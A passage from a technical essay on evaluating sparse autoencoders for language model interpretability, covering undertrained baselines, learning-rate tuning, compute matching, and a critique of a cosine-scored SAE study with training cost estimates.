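| 100 million | 0.290 | 0.320 | New method |
| 306 million | 0.269 | 0.269 | Equal |
| 500 million | 0.262 | 0.254 | Baseline |
| 1 billion | 0.256 | 0.238 | Baseline |

The curves cross where 0.04 = 0.7/√t, so t = (0.7/0.04)² ≈ 306, or about 306 million tokens. A researcher who stopped at 100 million tokens would report a lead of 0.03 for the new method. Running more seeds wouldn't reveal the problem, because every pair of runs would stop at the same point and give about the same lead. The Llama grid had a milder version of this problem: short runs hid much of the advantage of wider SAEs.

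In this example, the baseline improves 2.4 times as fast as the new method at every budget. But a steeper curve doesn't prove that the baseline will overtake. If the new method's error were 0.20 + 0.5/√t, both slopes would be the same, yet the new method would always stay ahead. Dooms's remark about the wide SAE is therefore a reason to train it longer, but we can't infer from it which method would end up with the lower error. For the Pythia SAEs, the baseline wasn't catching up, which is some evidence against a crossing soon after 70 million tokens.

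Fitting curves to short runs is a risky substitute for longer runs. If the two final errors differed by 0.03 instead of 0.04, the crossing would move from 306 million to 544 million tokens, but the gap at 100 million tokens would change by only 0.01.

The best check is to double the baseline's training budget and compare the resulting improvement with the new method's claimed lead. In the invented example, going from 100 to 200 million tokens lowers the baseline's error by 0.035, more than the new method's lead of 0.03, so the baseline hadn't converged closely enough to support the claim. If doubling the budget lowered the error by only 0.002, undertraining would be an unlikely explanation for the lead. The longer run needs its own learning-rate schedule, so it can't simply continue the finished run.

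If a longer run is too expensive, a few cheaper checks can raise suspicion:

- Plot the gap between the methods against the token budget. A gap that shrinks steadily could reverse.
- Count the baseline's live latents and the number of training tokens on which each one activates. Low figures suggest that the dictionary is too wide for the budget.
- Compare the baseline with a public SAE for the same model, layer, width and L0. If the public one is much better, the baseline is undertrained, badly tuned or broken.

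Broken runs do happen. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026), a study of a new SAE encoder, lists its 500-million-token reference runs and marks some as contaminated by their initialization.

### Other ways to weaken a baseline

A baseline can also lose because only the new method has a well-chosen learning rate. Wen, Hall and colleagues studied this problem in language model training in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025). Many researchers had claimed that new optimizers were up to twice as fast as AdamW, the standard one. But tuning only the learning rate in a common AdamW recipe made a model with 100 million parameters train up to twice as fast. Against well-tuned baselines, no optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast, and at 1.2 billion parameters the speedup fell to about 1.1 times.

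Giving both methods the same settings doesn't solve this, because their best settings may differ. Wen and colleagues found that the best weight decay, a setting that pulls weights toward zero, was about 0.6 for one optimizer and 0.1 for AdamW. Dooms and Wilhelm trained all their SAEs with a learning rate of 0.0001, but found by trial that the lookup vectors did better with a rate up to 100 times higher. They say they didn't finely optimize any settings, so deliberate tuning probably isn't the issue, but they report no learning-rate sweep for the baseline. A fair comparison would try as many values for the baseline as for the new method, at the full token budget. If the baseline's best value is the highest or lowest one tested, the range was too narrow.

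Checkpoints taken partway through a run can also mislead, because much of the final improvement comes when the learning rate falls. While the rate is high, the weights keep jumping around a good solution. A checkpoint at 100 million tokens from a run planned for 500 million will therefore usually be worse than a finished run of 100 million. Wen and colleagues found that two optimizers' loss curves could cross several times while the learning rate was falling, so a ranking halfway through training can differ from the final one. Readers can detect this problem by checking each run's planned length and its learning rate at the checkpoint. Each budget in the comparison should have its own finished run.

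In the tokenized SAE experiments, this effect probably worked against the new method. Dooms and Wilhelm measured the speed-up by finding when a tokenized SAE first reached the baseline's final score. An eighth of the way through their cosine schedule, the learning rate would still be about 96 percent of its peak if it falls to zero by the end. A tokenized SAE planned for a shorter run might have reached that score sooner. But an ordinary SAE planned for a shorter run might also have come close to its final score earlier, so the true speed-up could be larger or smaller than 6 to 10 times.

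SAEs trained on the same number of tokens can also use different amounts of compute. Gated SAEs use separate parts of the encoder to decide which latents are active and how large their values are. Training the first part requires running the decoder a second time. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues calculate that this raises the compute for each update by 50 percent, from 12dD to 18dD per token. To compensate, they gave the baseline a dictionary 50 percent wider. The gated SAEs still reconstructed better at every site tested, and the gap was larger when the widths were equal.

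This is a good way to match compute, but it leaves the baseline with more latents to train on the same number of tokens. According to Gao and colleagues' exponent, a dictionary 50 percent wider needs about 28 percent more tokens to converge. The baseline could instead have the same width as the new method and train on 50 percent more tokens. Running both versions of the baseline and comparing the new method with the better one would remove the doubt.

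The increase in total compute also depends on where the activations come from. Rajamanoharan and colleagues note that total training time usually rises by much less than 50 percent, because much of it goes to running the language model or reading from disk. With the earlier figures for Gemma-2-2B, and one SAE per pass through the model, total compute would rise by only 9 percent at 16,384 latents and 24 percent at 65,536. With activations already stored, it would rise by the full 50 percent. A researcher should therefore count all the compute each method would use in practice. They should also report the token budgets, since two SAEs trained with equal compute may not both have converged.

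Comparing the methods at equal compute favors the tokenized SAE. Its lookup table adds only 3 to 5 percent to training time, while the ordinary SAE with 49,152 latents needs eight times as much SAE compute per token as the tokenized one with 6,144. The ratio falls to about 3.3 when the compute for running GPT-2 up to layer 8 is included. Even if the two were equally good after convergence, the tokenized SAE would take less compute to train, although its lookup table takes up about twice as much memory as an ordinary SAE with 12,288 latents.

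### When faster training is the benefit

Most researchers have limited training budgets, so faster convergence is a real benefit even if the baseline would eventually do better. In the invented example, a researcher with 100 million tokens should choose the new method. But faster convergence only means that the method reaches a stated error with less training. It doesn't show that the method has a lower error once both have converged, or that its latents are better.

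The size of the speed-up also depends on the error at which the methods are compared. In the invented example, the new method needs 6.25 million tokens to reach the baseline's error after 25 million, so it is four times as fast. Measured against the baseline after 100 million tokens, it is only about 2.6 times as fast, and at 306 million it has no advantage. After 900 million tokens, the baseline's error is 0.24, which the new method can never reach. Stopping the baseline early therefore makes the speed-up look larger. This makes the Pythia speed-ups on the project page less convincing than the GPT-2 ones, since the Pythia SAEs trained on only 70 million tokens.

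On GPT-2, the evidence supports the claim that a tokenized SAE would need about 25 to 42 million training tokens, instead of 250 million, to reach the final scores of an ordinary 12,288-latent SAE. Dooms and Wilhelm suggest using this to train SAEs for all layers of a small model within an hour, which would help someone trying many versions of a circuit analysis. This saves little money on a single GPT-2 SAE, but the saving would matter more for a large suite if the speed-up holds for larger models and wider SAEs.

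Apart from speed, tokenized SAEs may also be worth using because their latents are more complex. In a blind comparison, Dooms and Wilhelm rated the complexity of latents from 1, for a single token, to 5, for deep meaning. The average was 3.0 for the tokenized TopK SAE and 1.7 for the ordinary one, and the tokenized latents also activated more consistently. They rated only 20 latents per SAE and call the result preliminary.

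## Cosine-scored autoencoders: which gains survive a properly trained baseline

Dooms and Wilhelm never tested tokenized SAEs against a fully trained baseline of equal size. *Size Doesn't Matter*, a June 2026 workshop paper by Silen Naihin and Lev Stambler, makes that kind of comparison for a different change to the SAE. It also compares the changed SAE with weaker baselines, and some of the advantages appear only in those comparisons.

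### Scoring by angle

A standard encoder scores each latent by the inner product of the activation and the latent's encoder direction. This equals their lengths multiplied by the cosine of the angle between them, so a latent can score high on a long activation that it barely resembles. BatchTopK keeps the highest scores across all tokens in a batch, so long activations can get more active latents at the expense of short ones.

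The language model itself depends much less on length. Each block of Qwen3-8B rescales the activation to a standard length before using it. Naihin and Stambler swapped either the directions or the lengths of activations between random pairs of tokens. Swapping directions changed the model's predictions 87 to 2,560 times as much as swapping lengths, depending on the layer. Length still matters a little, because each block adds its output to the unscaled activation, and the same output changes the direction of a long activation less than that of a short one.

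The new encoder computes

score = e^b × ‖x_c‖^a × cos(x_c, w) + bias

Here x_c is the activation minus the decoder bias, w is the latent's encoder direction, and a and b are learned during training. The score is an inner product again, up to a constant factor, when a = 1, and it does not depend on the length of x_c when a = 0.

Suppose one activation has length 10 and a cosine of 0.5 with some latent, and another has length 40 and a cosine of 0.2. The inner products are 5 and 8, so the poorly aligned activation scores higher. With a = 0.26, and leaving out e^b and the bias, the scores become 0.91 and 0.52, and the well-aligned activation has the higher score.

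The encoder can't discard the activation's length, because the decoder has to rebuild the activation at full size from the latents' values. In an early test of pure cosine scores with no learned scale, 97 percent of latents died and the SAE explained less than 1 percent of the variance. In the main runs, a version with one exponent for all latents settled at a = 0.258. The recommended version gives each latent its own exponent, which is the sum of a shared base and an individual offset. These exponents averaged 0.076, and none exceeded 0.5.

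The exponents started at 0, so we can't tell from these runs whether an exponent that started at 1 would fall. Naihin and Stambler take the results as evidence that training leads away from the inner product even when the model allows it, but they leave a sweep over starting values to future work.

### Three seeds at 500 million tokens

The main comparison used layer 18 of Qwen3-8B-Base, 65,536 latents, 80 active latents per token and the auxiliary loss. Naihin and Stambler trained each SAE on 500 million tokens of FineWeb text and repeated each method with three seeds. The interpretability figures come from a separate test of 1,000 latents per method.

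| Score | Standard | Shared exponent | Individual exponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.770 | 0.769 | 0.771 |
| Probing accuracy, one latent | 0.667 ± 0.003 | 0.808 ± 0.006 | 0.813 ± 0.013 |
| Latents judged interpretable | 20.1% | 21.3% | 19.2% |

Cosine scoring matches the baseline on reconstruction and interpretability but raises probing accuracy by 0.146, about four times the smallest reliable difference in Chanin's audit (0.035). That threshold covers only evaluation noise, so repeated training runs are needed to account for variation between seeds. A t-test on the three-seed averages gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.11 to 0.18 for the gain, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

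The gain is uneven across the eight datasets. In the one seed with a full breakdown, accuracy rose from 0.644 to 0.992 on identifying languages, from 0.515 to 0.813 on programming languages, and by 0.15 to 0.20 on three sets of professions. On product categories, sentiment and news topics, the changes were +0.003, −0.035 and +0.030, which average to about zero. So the whole gain comes from five datasets, three of which use the same collection of biographies.

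Undertraining doesn't explain the gain either. If the baseline just learned more slowly, longer training should narrow the gap, as in the invented example of crossing curves. But in a separate three-seed sweep at 50 million tokens, SAEs of the same width on Qwen3-8B differed by 0.076, and after 500 million tokens the gap was about twice as large.

### Gains that disappear with the auxiliary loss

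Without the auxiliary loss, the cosine encoder also seems to reconstruct better. At layer 27, with 16,384 latents, 50 million tokens and three seeds, the shared-exponent version explained 0.737 of the variance, while the standard SAE, most of whose latents had died, explained 0.657. On Gemma-2-2B, 54 to 69 percent of the standard SAE's latents died, compared with at most 0.1 percent of the cosine SAE's.

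The auxiliary loss removes nearly all of this advantage. At layer 18, individual exponents led by 0.016 without the loss. With it, the shared-exponent version scored 0.707 after 50 million tokens and the standard SAE scored 0.709. At layer 9, there was a lead of 0.035 without the loss, but with it the variants differed by at most 0.006. The runs without the loss had a quarter as many latents, so width may explain part of the change. But the tie at 500 million tokens is strong evidence that cosine scoring gives no useful reconstruction advantage under a normal training recipe.

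Naihin and Stambler call the runs without the auxiliary loss a research-only stress test, which is fair. However, several of their other claims depend on those runs:

- The cosine SAE is about three times as parameter-efficient. This compares a 16,384-latent cosine SAE with a standard one that had three times as many latents, three times as many of them active, and slightly better reconstruction (0.751 against 0.737).
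- It has about 4.5 times as many interpretable latents. The share of live latents judged interpretable was about the same, so the difference comes from dead latents.
- A wider standard dictionary doesn't help. Tripling the width raised the share of dead latents from 77 to 89 percent.

The main text also uses the last result as evidence that the probing gain isn't due to limited capacity. It can't support this, because the headline baseline had essentially no dead latents. A better test would compare the cosine SAE with a standard SAE two or three times as wide, trained with the auxiliary loss on and enough tokens to train the extra latents.

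Naihin and Stambler also mark some of their 500-million-token reference results as "init-contaminated", but don't say which of the two SAEs had the problem. It may have been the cosine SAE. Its starting scale, e^b = √d, has no counterpart in the standard encoder and can kill every latent, as it did at layer 8 of Mistral-7B, where activations have an average length of 6.3 but √d is 64. Whichever SAE was affected, those results can't show an advantage for either method.

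### Checking the baseline against somebody else's SAE

A broken baseline can go unnoticed no matter how many seeds are run, because every run repeats the same mistake. Comparing the baseline with an SAE from another team is a good protection against this. Naihin and Stambler used one that Karvonen had trained on 500 million tokens with the same recipe but different code.

They sorted tokens by activation length and scored each quarter separately. In the longest quarter, their baseline produced reconstructions 9.5 times as long as the inputs, with an explained variance of −184. Karvonen's SAE also did badly there, scoring −136, so a fault in their own training code is probably not the cause. The cosine SAEs scored 0.33 and 0.25, which is far better but still poor.

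These negative scores are hard to reconcile with the baseline's overall score of 0.770. Errors that large on a quarter of the tokens would fit that score only if the activations in that quarter had less than a 200th of the overall variance. Naihin and Stambler attribute the discrepancy to low variance within the quarter, but variance that low seems implausible for the longest activations. The negative scores and the overall score more likely come from different samples of tokens or different calculations.

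The independent SAE may not match the baseline exactly. Naihin and Stambler probably used one by Karvonen that is listed on Neuronpedia, a site for browsing SAE latents. It was trained for layer 18 and has 65,000 latents and an L0 of 80. Its file path names Qwen3-8B, the chat-tuned model, whereas Naihin and Stambler trained on the base model. More importantly, comparing the baseline with a second SAE trained by the same recipe can reveal a bug, but not whether the recipe was badly chosen.

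The appendix with this check also reports a probing accuracy of 0.679, compared with 0.667 for the baseline. This number is not comparable to the headline 0.770, which is a reconstruction score.

### The claimed tenfold saving in tokens

Naihin and Stambler write that a cosine SAE trained on 50 million tokens has higher probing accuracy than the standard SAE trained on 500 million, by 0.173 at layer 9 and 0.087 at layer 27. They describe this as a tenfold saving. According to the appendix, the standard SAE in this comparison is the independent one, so the two SAEs differ in training code as well as in encoder and token budget.

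The saving would be real only if the standard SAE needed 500 million tokens to reach its score. At layer 18 it apparently didn't. Its accuracy there after 50 million tokens was 0.530, 0.694 and 0.731 in different experiments, and two of these are above the 0.667 it had after 500 million. The spread also suggests that the evaluations differed, so comparing accuracies from separate experiments is risky. If the standard SAE's accuracy barely changes with training, a cosine SAE that beats it after a short run is more accurate but hasn't been shown to learn faster.

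Good reconstruction requires the longer run. At layer 18, the cosine SAE explained 0.707 of the variance after 50 million tokens and 0.769 after 500 million. Stopping at 50 million would preserve much of the probing accuracy but leave about a quarter more variance unexplained than the longer run does.

### Does the standard SAE lack the concepts?

Naihin and Stambler argue that the standard SAE uses most of its latents on activation length and never learns many of the concepts in the probing test. They paired latents from the two SAEs if their decoder directions had a cosine above 0.7 and their values had a correlation of 0.7 or more across tokens. When they restricted probing to the only 8,661 pairs that qualified, the gap between the SAEs shrank from 0.149 to 0.020, so they attribute about 87 percent of the original gap to features that only the cosine SAE found.

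The pairing needs a control, because SAEs that differ only in their seed also disagree about many latents. Two of the standard SAEs from the three-seed comparison would provide one. The rule also depends on the score, so two latents with the same direction can fail to qualify because only one responds to length.

Their own swap experiment is stronger evidence, and it supports the opposite conclusion. They took SAEs trained on 50 million tokens and, without changing the weights, computed the latents' values with the other method's score.

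| Trained weights | Score used for reading | Explained variance | Probing accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Inner product | 0.709 | 0.694 |
| Standard | Cosine | 0.599 | 0.763 |
| Cosine | Cosine | 0.707 | 0.766 |
| Cosine | Inner product | 0.612 | 0.698 |

When the standard SAE's weights are read with the cosine score instead of the inner product, they are almost as good for probing as the cosine SAE's. So at this budget the standard SAE had learned directions for these concepts, but the inner product made them hard to find. Swapping the score isn't a practical substitute for training with the cosine score, because it makes reconstruction much worse. Naihin and Stambler don't report the swap at 500 million tokens, where the gap between the two SAEs is about twice as large.

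Part of the reason may be that the probe chooses its latent by comparing average values, and a few very long activations can dominate an average of inner products. The activations behind the standard SAE's unpaired latents were on average 48 times as long as an ordinary token's. The probe could therefore choose a latent that mostly responds to length over a selective latent for French. This fits another of their findings, that both SAEs have a selective latent for French text and one for Python code, even though the standard SAE did badly on the language and programming datasets.

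The advantage also persisted with ordinary TopK, which selects a fixed number of latents for each token. A token's vector length scales all its inner products equally, so it has little effect on which latents are selected. It still affects their values, which are the probe's input.

The cosine SAE may be more useful in practice even if the standard one contains the same concepts. When Naihin and Stambler removed 500 latents chosen by a probe, the effect on the target concept was similar (0.37 for the cosine SAE and 0.44 for the standard one), but the cosine SAE had much smaller side effects (0.017 versus 0.30). This matters for removing a concept without disturbing the rest of the model. The advantage may have the same cause as the probing gain, though, since a probe chose the latents.

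### What a better baseline might change

The baseline's learning rate is the most obvious setting to retune. Naihin and Stambler say they use the SAEBench recipe, but their rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ is a sixth of the peak rate that Karvonen and colleagues published. Naihin and Stambler also tested other learning rates and report that the cosine encoder reconstructed better at every one. They probably ran those tests without the auxiliary loss, since the two methods reconstruct equally well with it on. The tests also didn't measure probing.

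The model card for another Qwen3-8B SAE, *sae_qwen3_8b_L24_d65k_k80*, gives a reason to try higher learning rates. It lists an explained variance of about 0.804 for an SAE with the same width and L0, trained at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ on about 100 million tokens. That SAE is for layer 24, so the comparison with 0.770 at layer 18 is only suggestive.

Naihin and Stambler gave long activations less weight in the loss, which closed at most 6.8 percent of the probing gap. But those activations still competed for slots and produced large latent values, so the result doesn't show what would happen without them. Removing the longest activations from the baseline's training data, as Goodfire did by excluding sequence-start positions, could have a larger effect.

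The main comparison also uses only one L0, 80 active latents, and the lead might be smaller at 20 or 200. JumpReLU and gated SAEs remain untested.

The size of the gain depends on the language model. On Gemma-2-2B it was 0.034, about the smallest difference that one evaluation of each SAE can detect. On Pythia and Falcon models, which normalize activations differently, the cosine encoder lost its advantage in deep layers, though some of those runs used only 5 million tokens. Randomly rescaling the activations during training also hurt the cosine encoder's reconstruction more than the standard SAE's.

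All the results for the cosine encoder appear to come from Naihin and Stambler themselves. They have released their code and one headline SAE for each method, so other researchers can test the probing gain without training an SAE. The sae-probes test would be a good choice because it has a wider range of datasets, which would show whether the gain extends beyond languages, code and professions.

### The price of nine runs

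Testing three methods with three seeds each takes nine runs of 500 million tokens. Layer 18 is the 19th of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers if numbering starts at 0, and running the model that far takes about 7.3 GFLOP per token. By the earlier formula, training one SAE of this width takes another 3.2 GFLOP per token. In a separate run, the model therefore uses more compute than the SAE, and sharing its activations across runs saves much of the total. The table uses the H100 speed and the $2.50 hourly rent assumed earlier.

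| Arrangement | FLOPs | H100 hours | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine separate runs | 4.7 × 10¹⁹ | 79 | $199 |
| One pass per seed, shared by three methods | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ | 43 | $107 |
| One pass shared by all nine | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 30 | $76 |

The middle arrangement is probably the best. Each SAE needs about 8.6 GB of memory at full precision, so nine plus the model would exceed an H100's 80 GB, while three fit easily. This arrangement also allows a different order of training text for each seed. In a single pass, all nine SAEs are trained on the same text in the same order, so the seeds change only the starting weights.

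An RTX 3090 has room for the model and one SAE at a time. Nine separate runs on it would take about 300 hours and cost $60. Roughly 23 hours of each run go to the language model. *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B* reports collecting activations at about 5,440 tokens per second. At that speed, 500 million tokens take 25.5 hours, so the 23-hour estimate is at least realistic for a model of this size.

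These prices leave out evaluation, failed runs and the cosine encoder's 8 to 10 percent longer training time. Three more baseline runs at other learning rates, with one seed each, would cost about $20 on the same card.
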